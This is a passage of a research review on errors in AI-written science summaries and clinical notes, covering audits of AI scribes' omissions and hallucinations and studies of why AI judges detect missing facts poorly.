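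In a larger set of constructed questions, the separate check rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones, a low false-alarm rate of about 6%. The wrong claims misstated how much of a question a paper had answered. None concerned the dose or patient group in a trial, but a separate comparison with the full text seems worth testing on those errors too.

### Whether broader wording helps lay readers

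In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch questions whether broader wording is a fault. He argues that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, and that an abstract is too cautious a standard for judging such explanations. The discussion sections of papers routinely go further than abstracts, and the study's coding cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Grawitch also ran the study's prompts on his own text with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same errors, though he notes that this is only an anecdote.

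The objection works well against changes of tense like the one in the surgery example, but less well against the dulaglutide summary, which a doctor could read as applying to years of treatment. Abstracts are also not always the cautious part of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a language model often judged the main result to be stated more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion, although the study covered only one model and a few journals.

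Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the original claim, because the paper's authors may have avoided a broader one for lack of evidence. They accept that broad statements can make science easier to follow, and that the public wants to know what a result means for them. But in the Live Science article *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it turns out to have changed the meaning.

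Peters and colleagues later tested how people read such wording. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 experts to rate 18 findings on a five-point scale from "applies only to the people studied" to "applies to everyone". Laypeople rated generic versions about a third of a point higher than psychologists did and about half a point higher than biomedical researchers. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave still higher ratings.

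The participants also chose the best way to report a result. Most of the laypeople (106) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 12 chose the same claim without "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified claim in 26 of 50 runs, often with the explanation that non-experts would understand it more easily.

The results also cast doubt on one remedy proposed in the 2025 study, that developers make chatbots report findings in the past tense. This would lower the rate of generalised conclusions as the study counted them. But laypeople read past-tense findings much more broadly than the specialists did, so "dulaglutide was effective" may do less to stop them overgeneralising than a summary that keeps the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

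## Errors found in AI-written clinical notes and summaries

A doctor reading a colleague's note usually has no recording of the appointment to check it against, whereas a summary's claim that a drug "was effective" can be checked against the trial. Many notes now start as a draft from an AI scribe, a product that listens to a consultation and writes it up for the doctor to correct and sign. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites a directory that listed more than 88 such products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

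### How often clinicians found errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 450 notes written by GPT-4, nearly all from transcripts of mock consultations between doctors and actors. Fifty doctors checked the notes on a platform called CREOLA, with two doctors reviewing each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

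The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The percentages understate the gap because the transcripts are much longer than the notes. The average note contained about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and left out about 3.8 sentences from the transcript.

Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 cases of mixed-up context and 20 unsupported claims about causes. A negation here is a statement that denies a clinically relevant fact, so this is the closest any of these audits comes to counting polarity errors. Negations made up 0.4% of sentences, or one for every eight notes. Most were in the treatment plan and contradicted what the doctor or patient had said, and the researchers considered them the most worrying type.

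These averages don't describe any one product, because they combine 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Across one series of prompt revisions, serious omissions fell from 61 to 0 in 25 notes. In another experiment, serious hallucinations rose from 4 with an ordinary structured prompt to 25 when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the starting prompts.

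Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 real emergency visits in San Francisco. Two junior emergency doctors reviewed each summary. They found that 47% omitted relevant information, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% misreported something in the original note. Only 33% had no errors at all. These figures are bound to be much higher than a rate per sentence, because a single error makes the whole summary count as faulty. The hallucination rate was also inflated because, in 15 of the 48 hallucinations, GPT-4 had filled in text that was blacked out to protect the patient's privacy.

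Doctors who use such tools notice omissions too. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a tool built into their hospital's records software. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements 5 times. These counts aren't error rates, because the physicians chose what to comment on. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, which may have kept some relevant notes out of the summaries, but the physicians often pointed out that a missing fact was in a note the tool had summarised.

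### A census of three scribes

All of those summaries came from versions of GPT-4 released in 2023. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed commercial scribes on the same 142 mock or scripted consultations. The scribes wrote most of the 565 notes in August 2026.

AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one type of error in each of 11 passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and discarded more than half as unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute the remaining 5,898, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed.

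A total of 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Because many findings describe the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that the notes contained about 265 distinct errors. Access to a patient record, which the scribes did not have, might have prevented some of them. If invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

A physician on the team reviewed 21 of the findings the models had kept, without knowing which had been kept, and upheld 20. An outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also upheld all 13 of the rejected findings mixed in with these. Either the models had rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. The researchers sell evaluation tools, although they used none of their own products here and have released the method.

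### Reversals, lost allergies and changes of degree

Some of the errors are plain reversals. In the emergency department study, GPT-4 reported a negative HINTS exam as positive. The exam is a set of eye-movement tests that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient. In another summary, GPT-4 described an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. One of the scribes in the census wrote that a patient denied any swelling or redness, although the patient had complained of inflamed knees and the doctor had found both swelling and redness. The census pass that looked for reversals produced 24 of the surviving findings.

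Draper and colleagues give an example of an invented denial, in which a scribe writes "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. This is an unsupported claim, not a polarity error, but a doctor reading the note can't tell which it is.

AI scribes have left out allergies, recorded them as absent, and invented them. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 acted consultations to five scribes. In one consultation, a pregnant woman said she was allergic to aspirin, and two of the five scribes left this out. A scribe tested in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known", which is worse than leaving it out because a later doctor may see no reason to ask. In the census, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible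 answer and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Missing or wrong information about allergies and medication was the largest group in the census, with 111 findings.

Other errors change the degree of a finding without reversing it. In the chart-summary study, a cardiology note described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe", but the summary called it "moderate". Kahl and colleagues counted this altered qualifier as a hallucination. The change could affect whether the patient gets treatment.

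Notes can make a statement more or less certain than it originally was. In the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues audited, the third most common problem, after missing facts and outright errors, was recording something uncertain as certain, such as the "little contusion" written down as a definite diagnosis. AI scribes make similar errors with plans. In the census, one scribe recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and one listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. Four of the seven scribes that Draper and colleagues tested added a diagnosis the doctor had not made, typically an enlarged prostate.

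The only error that Anderson and colleagues rated as potentially fatal made a definite plan tentative. A doctor decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a specific antibiotic. The AI scribe wrote that the doctor would consider admission and would give antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

### Why omissions are 23% of errors in one audit and 86% in another

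Two earlier audits also found that most errors were omissions. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) ran transcripts of 14 acted consultations through ChatGPT-4 three times each and counted an average of 23.6 errors per case. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read scripts based on real appointments to two commercial AI scribes and then check the drafts for errors. They found 127 in 44 notes.

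| Audit | Notes | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Checklist of expected facts | 86% |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | Comparison with a transcript | 84% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Review by the doctors who had read the scripts | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Checklist of expected facts | 76% |
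| Fox and colleagues | 565 | AI search, then attempts to refute each finding | 23% |

Differences between the products explain some of this. In the study by Biro and colleagues, the same people reviewed both scribes, and the shares still differed by 29 percentage points. The type of input a scribe receives also matters. The scribe that recorded the prawn allergy as "nil known" worked from video of patients' medication histories, and it made 36 errors of commission but only 10 omissions in 2,160 items.

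A checklist also makes omissions easier to find than invented facts, because it lists everything that should be in the note, while an invented fact may not match any item. Anderson and colleagues reused the checklists from the ChatGPT-4 study, so their high figure is not independent of the earlier one.

Fox and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how strict the reviewers were. To test this, they had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, under two sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, which were to reject a finding if the note was at all defensible, it accepted 9.3%. Under the lenient instructions, which were to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, it accepted 79%. The share of notes with at least one error was 28% under the strict instructions and 97% under the lenient ones. When GPT-5.5 used the strict instructions,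 the share was 55%.

This is good evidence that an error rate means little without the standard used to judge errors, but strictness can't explain the low share of omissions. Omissions were only 28% of the errors accepted under the lenient instructions. They were 31% of all 1,295 proposed errors, so accepting every proposal would still have left their share well below 54%. The shortage must have arisen before the review. Only one of the 11 targeted passes looked for omissions, and AI models often overlook missing facts unless they have a list to check. Claude Opus 5 may also have discarded many omissions as unimportant.

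The results also depend on the definition of an omission. A model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and classified 10 as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some other evaluations count a fact as missing if it isn't in the section where a doctor would look for it.

Two of the audits have similar omission rates when we count affected notes instead of individual errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians rated AI drafts of notes from their own appointments with real patients. They found an accidental omission in 18% of 356 notes, compared with 15.4% in the census. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the physicians typically worked from memory about four hours after the appointment, while the census used transcripts.

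According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England expects any organisation that adopts a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate. But two suppliers using different methods could truthfully report error rates of 28% and 97% for the same set of notes.

### Frequency and harm

Three of the audits rated how serious each error was. Asgari and colleagues called an error serious if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The other two used numerical scales, and in the table, errors that scored 4 or more out of 5 count as serious.

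| Audit | Omissions rated serious | Hallucinations rated serious | Omissions as a share of all serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 17% (286 of 1,712) | 44% (84 of 191) | 77% |
| Draper and colleagues | 5% | 19% | 60% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11% (7 of 64) | 22% (9 of 41) | 30% |

In all three studies, a hallucination was at least twice as likely as an omission to be serious. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. But omissions were so much more common in the notes they studied that serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations by more than three to one. Omissions were also involved in 9 of the 13 most severe errors that Anderson and colleagues found.

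The percentage of omissions that are serious depends on how many trivial ones the reviewers counted. A doctor who marks every relevant sentence missing from a note will include many harmless omissions, which lowers the percentage. Counting sentences may also exaggerate the total number of omissions, because an AI scribe that leaves out one topic can omit several sentences of the conversation.

The physicians who rated their own notes reported slightly more serious hallucinations than serious omissions. They had no transcript and may have forgotten some of what was missing. Biro and colleagues point out that doctors have to recall a detail to notice its omission, whereas they can recognise an invented one when they read it. Chance could also explain the difference, since the whole study had only 23 serious ratings.

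In the emergency department study, omissions were rated more harmful on average than hallucinations. One senior doctor scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.67 for omissions, 0.42 for hallucinations and 0.70 for misreported facts. Many of the hallucinations concerned blacked-out text or routine follow-up advice, which may have lowered their average. The highest score for a single error was still a 6 for a hallucination, in which GPT-4 filled a blacked-out diagnosis with "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4, one of them in a summary that left out an emergency stroke alert.

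All of these scores estimate what could happen if nobody corrected the error. In the pilot with real patients, doctors made no edits to 143 of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied figures. Some of those 143 drafts may have needed none, since the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated.

### Notes written by people

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each. With one of their best prompts, GPT-4 made 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. They conclude that careful prompting can bring AI error rates below human ones.

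But the two sets of figures come from different reviewers, and another method can find many more errors in human notes. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the British notes.

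Asgari and colleagues also had the same reviewers check both the AI's notes and notes written by members of their own clinical team, which allows a fairer comparison. The clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than the AI's but slightly more hallucinations.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models, in hospital records for patients with acute poisoning.

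| Errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Both models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians, while the small differences in fabrications were not statistically significant. The evidence on hallucinations is mixed. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own study, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same appointments. That study relied on a single yes-or-no question, and the rate for doctors' notes may be so high because reviewers counted details that the doctors knew from elsewhere.

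## Clinical notes with one fact removed: what AI judges notice

Omissions made up a much smaller share of the errors in the audit that used AI models to search for them than in the audits by people, possibly because AI models often fail to notice when something is missing. In a companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes. Both notes in a pair describe the same consultation, but one contains a planted error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

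The researchers work at Composo, an evaluation company that could benefit if buyers decided ordinary AI judges weren't good enough. But the researchers also tested Composo's own judge, which did no better than most of the others, and released the pairs, prompts and judgements.

### Building an answer key from the transcript

The usual way to score an AI-written note is to compare it with a clinician's note. Fox and colleagues rejected this approach because every clinician-written note they checked contained errors. If a doctor left out an allergy, an AI scribe that recorded it correctly could lose marks.

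They built their own answer key instead:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note must contain, each with a short supporting quotation.
2. Three further checks by AI models look for unsupported facts, facts that are too trivial or missing from the list, and information from outside the transcript. A list with serious problems gets one revision, and the researchers normally discard it if the problems remain.
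3. The list guides repairs to the clinician's note, which becomes the "clean" note.
4. The researchers remove, add or alter one fact to create the flawed twin.

The first extraction prompt produced serious problems in a third of the lists from the British recordings, partly because it turned garbled audio into definite facts. The final version reduced that share to 7%. In a test on 27 consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. However, 17 of the 98 repaired notes failed the strictest final check, and a clean note may still omit details that are in the transcript but not on the list.

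### Why 44% of complete removals failed

The researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, but a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of the results. In most of the other 55, the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so deleting one mention of such a fact would still leave another. For example, a discharge letter might list a penicillin allergy under "Allergies" and later explain that doctors chose doxycycline because of it.

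The main tests used 293 of the omission pairs. The fact was completely missing from the note in 150 of these, partly present in 86, and still fully stated elsewhere in 57, usually under a different heading. Fox and colleagues count these 57 as omissions because a doctor who checks only the expected heading would miss the fact. But by the usual definition, a note that still states the fact is complete, so a judge that does not flag it may be right.

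### Which facts matter

The benchmark also uses a written rubric to grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two successive models from the same company barely agreed when they graded without the rubric (a kappa of 0.177). Two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.662 when they used the rubric on a different set of details. The rubric also made the grades more severe. A clinician from outside the study later used it to grade 12 errors from the scribe census. The clinician's grades matched the existing ones on nine errors and differed by one level on the other three.

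Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a purpose-built detector had found in AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those. Of 250 candidates from a system based on an AI judge, at least one clinician considered 83 meaningful, and both agreed on 17.

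### Comparing a note with its clean twin

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model with reasoning switched off. The designs combine three choices. With some prompts, the judge checks only whether the transcript supports everything in the note; with others, it also checks whether anything important is missing. The judge answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers once, or eight times with the results averaged.

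If $s_{\text{flawed}}$ and $s_{\text{clean}}$ are a judge's scores for the two notes in a pair, then

$$\text{Paired discrimination} = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

The two middle results columns of the table show paired discrimination, which is 1 for a judge that always ranks the flawed note lower and 0.5 for one that guesses. The last two columns show how often each judge flags a note shown on its own.

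| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
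| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In four of the designs, the prompts cover only support, so a judge that follows them should ignore omissions and score near 0.5. The prompts in the other four also cover completeness, so their scores of 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions are a failure.

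Even the best of these, in the last row, ranked the flawed note lower in only 43% of omission pairs. It scored both notes the same in 41% and ranked the flawed one higher in 16%. The judge did somewhat better when the missing fact was critical (0.683) or when no trace of it remained in the note (0.690). When the whole fact survived elsewhere in the note, the judge scored 0.526, close to guessing.

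### Judging one note at a time

A hospital checking an AI-written note has no error-free version to compare it with, so false alarms matter as much as detection. Fox and colleagues treat a false-alarm rate above 10% as too high for practical use.

The two yes-or-no designs that check completeness flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean ones. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 notes have a material omission. At the eight-answer version's rates, the judge would flag about 8 of those 20 and about 26 of the other 80. A flagged note would have a 25% chance of containing an omission, hardly more than the 20% for a note picked at random.

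The scoring designs raised fewer false alarms but caught very few omissions. The best of them flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much, because the AUROC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58 across all eight designs.

The best design did much better on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians labelled single wrong statements. It caught 51% of the texts with an error at a 10% false-alarm rate, even though it had no transcript to check them against.

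The same design did much better on real notes from Fox and colleagues' census of three scribes than on the planted omissions. It flagged 29.9% of 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 9.8% of 174 notes with no confirmed error, the latter just within the 10% limit. The judge may have been reacting to other mistakes in the same notes, since a real note often has several. AI models had also found the omissions in the census, so these may be the ones that such models notice most easily.

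### Five attempted remedies

The first three remedies are the choices in the table, and each mostly changed how readily the judge raised an alarm.

When the one-answer, yes-or-no prompt also included completeness, the judge's detection of omissions rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. The researchers made the same change on MEDEC, which contains no omissions. The judge flagged more of the texts with an error (97%, up from 88%) and more of the error-free ones (73%, up from 53%). At a matched false-alarm rate of 10%, detection was identical with both prompts.

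In the one-answer design that checks completeness, replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score reduced detection from 40.3% to 4.7% and false alarms from 31.8% to 5.7%.

Averaging eight scores from the judge instead of using one broke many ties. With the completeness prompt, the judge ranked 43% of omission pairs correctly, up from 27%, but the share it ranked the wrong way round also rose, from about 10% to 16%.

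Each of these changes improved paired discrimination by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average, and together they raised it from 0.500 to 0.634. The gain was too small to make any of the designs useful on single notes.

The prompt for Composo's own judge included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions, which is above the researchers' limit. The improvement is a partial exception to the pattern, but paired discrimination reached only 0.556, compared with about 0.89 for added or altered facts.

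The researchers also searched for better prompts automatically with GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, revises it using a description of its mistakes, and keeps the revision if it scores better. When they applied GEPA to the best of the eight designs, the resulting prompt scored 0.004 higher in paired discrimination on 47 consultations not used in the search. Another search, on a different type of checker, found a prompt that scored 0.052 higher on the 20 consultations used to select it but 0.023 lower on the unseen ones.

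A more promising prompt, the winner of an earlier search, told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. With reasoning off and answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the judge had little room to do this, and it flagged 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of clean ones. With reasoning on, the same prompt was one of the study's two working detectors.

### Another model, and room to reason

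The evidence that these remedies fail therefore applies mainly to judges that answer without reasoning. Fox and colleagues chose these settings because they considered them typical of the cost and speed limits in real products. They later tested some of the same prompts with a reasoning budget on 131 omission pairs. Paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.670 for a plain completeness prompt, but only from 0.635 to 0.649 for a more elaborate prompt with eight worked examples.

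Reasoning did not close the gap, because it also improved results for added and altered facts, although that comparison had only 20 pairs with such facts. Nobody repeated the automatic search with reasoning on, so it might still find a better prompt that way.

The researchers also ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model. Paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 for added or altered facts, and 0.551 and 0.683 for omissions, so the gap remained. Single-note detection was clearly better. One design flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and only 1% to 4% of the clean notes. It still missed about four omissions in five, but it raised few enough false alarms that a hospital could use it.

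Reasoning can't be switched off in the Gemini model, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement. As judges, both models detected additions better than omissions. The stronger claim, that a single prompt can't usefully detect omissions in single notes, applies only to the GPT model at its restricted settings.

### Why a gap is hard to notice

Fox and colleagues say AI judges can miss an omission because it leaves no text to check. If a note leaves out a drug, the judge has to identify the drug before it can detect the omission.

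The explanation draws on *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. *AbsenceBench* scored answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of the lines it listed that were actually missing.

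The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but 30.9% on code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with an average of 69.6%.

Three models also searched for lines that the researchers had inserted into the poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. On missing lines, they scored between 29% and 74%. Even with both versions of a document, the models evidently found deletions harder to spot than insertions.

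Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the model's attention heads work. Each head compares the current position with a vector, called a key, for each earlier token, and gives more weight to the tokens whose keys match best. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no tokens in the text, and so no keys for the heads to match.

To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the attention explanation but don't prove it. The markers also reveal where lines are missing and how many, which would help whatever the cause.

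There seem to be no published AbsenceBench scores for the leading models of 2026. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still gives 71.2% as the top score among the original 14 models. Scores also depend on the method. A May 2026 entry on Wizwand's results page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on code when its pipeline used computer code to find the missing lines.

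Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their tasks, because the remaining lines are exact copies. Such a program would not work on a clinical note, which rewords the conversation and leaves most of it out on purpose. A judge has to recognise which omissions matter. A high AbsenceBench score would therefore not show that a model can find a missing allergy. Markers wouldn't help either, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omission.

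People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the planted omissions and the planted factual errors. But the study is weak evidence that people notice omissions better than AI judges do, because the task was different and the physicians missed most of the omissions and errors.

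### The same weakness in other tasks

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot answers to medical questions. An answer counted as incomplete if it left out something a patient needed to make a safe decision. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

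Here too, changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold for flagging an answer as incomplete. With worked examples and an instruction to look for missing information, GPT-5 Mini found 84% of the incomplete answers in one dataset, up from 68%, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Llama 3.3's AUROC, however, rose from 0.53 to 0.63 on the same dataset with a simpler rating scale, so prompting sometimes helps more than DeLucia and colleagues conclude.

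When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% they named entirely different things. For example, a clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's criticism was that the answer needed more about when to stop exercising and which conditions make exercise unsafe. A developer who revised the answer based on the judge's criticism would leave out the warning about falling weights.

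When the judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, it was usually because they flagged a missing detail that the clinician considered optional. When they missed an incomplete answer, they most often showed no sign of detecting the clinician's concern. The attention explanation can account for the missed omissions but not for the disagreements about importance, which better detection alone would not fix.

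GPT-5 Mini classified these reasons, and the judges had no source document to list facts from, so the study is not an exact replication. It also doesn't compare removed facts with added or altered ones.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, but outside medicine. Models reviewed answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a set that contain a double letter. Some keys included a wrong word, and others were missing a correct one. Models detected the wrong words six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

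That ratio does not account for false alarms. The models reported extra words 30 percentage points more often when a key contained them than when it was correct. For missing words, the difference was 9 points, which could be due to chance. On lists of synonyms, the models did worse than chance, reporting missing words more often when the list was complete than when the researchers had removed one.

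Chen and colleagues also found that models were better at judging words one at a time than at listing all the correct ones. Turning on reasoning almost eliminated this difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 when a simple rule defined the answer, because the models could then check each word against the rule. No such rule determines what a clinical note must contain, so reasoning may help less there.

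## Three ways to search for missing facts

A judge asked only whether a note is complete has no specific statement to check. Models do much better when they have a list of facts established in the consultation and can look for each one in the note. A fact-listing pipeline and a single long prompt both work this way. A newer method, COVERAGE-TRACE, edits the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely.

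### Weighting facts by their effect on a diagnosis

An early medical version of fact-listing comes from Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*. It scores the summary of a patient's history that a doctor uses to work out what might be wrong. GPT-4 carries out every step:

1. It lists the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient, without seeing the summary.
2. From the same conversation, it lists up to ten possible diagnoses and rates each as probable, possible or unlikely.
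3. It compares the facts with the summary and marks the missing ones, including any that the summary gives only in part.
4. It grades each fact by how much the list of diagnoses depends on it. A critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
5. For each diagnosis, it groups the supporting and opposing facts by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of $n$ facts gets a uniqueness score of $1/n$.

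The uniqueness score gives more weight to a fact that is the only clue to an unlikely diagnosis. A patient's fondness for iceberg lettuce is normally irrelevant, but it could be the only clue to a Listeria infection. Fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, so leaving one of them out of a summary matters less.

If $i_f$ is the importance of fact $f$ and $u_f$ its highest uniqueness score, the summary's score is

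$$\text{Omission score} = \sum_{f\ \text{omitted}} \max(i_f,\, u_f)$$

In one example, a doctor calls in a woman with heart failure because her haemoglobin is low. GPT-4's summary describes her tiredness but omits the haemoglobin result (1) and her slightly reduced heart function (0.5). It also omits a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the fact that she has not been short of breath (0.1 each). The omissions total 1.8, and more than half of that comes from the haemoglobin result, which was the reason for the visit.

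Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on its importance. The doctors saw GPT-4's answers to most of the questions and changed any they disagreed with, which probably raised the agreement.

GPT-4's own summaries omitted an average of 3.7 facts, and Llama 2 70B's omitted 9.8. For the GPT-4 summaries, neither ROUGE, which measures word overlap, nor BERTScore, which measures embedding similarity, correlated significantly with the omission scores, so a hospital could not use either metric as a simpler substitute for those scores.

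Weighting facts by diagnosis can understate the danger of an omission. A penicillin allergy does little to explain a patient's cough, so MED-OMIT could give it the lowest weight, even though omitting it could kill her. Schumacher and colleagues also did not measure how often the method reports omissions in complete summaries, and their score has no threshold for sending a summary back to a doctor.

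### Checking each fact separately

Fox and colleagues addressed both problems with a pipeline that grades facts by their effect on care and turns the results into a decision about each note:

1. Claude Opus 5 reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. A program stops the run if any of the note's text has slipped into the prompt.
2. GPT-5.5 removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or unsuitable for a note, which leaves about 38. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could change what the next clinician does or remove a safety net.
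3. GPT-5.4 reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It does not see the grades, which might affect how hard it looks.
4. GPT-5.5 takes a second look at the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

On the benchmark of planted errors where the ordinary judges failed, the pipeline flagged 72 of 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of 112 clean notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. Each flag specifies the missing fact, so a doctor can directly check whether the note records, for example, a clindamycin allergy.

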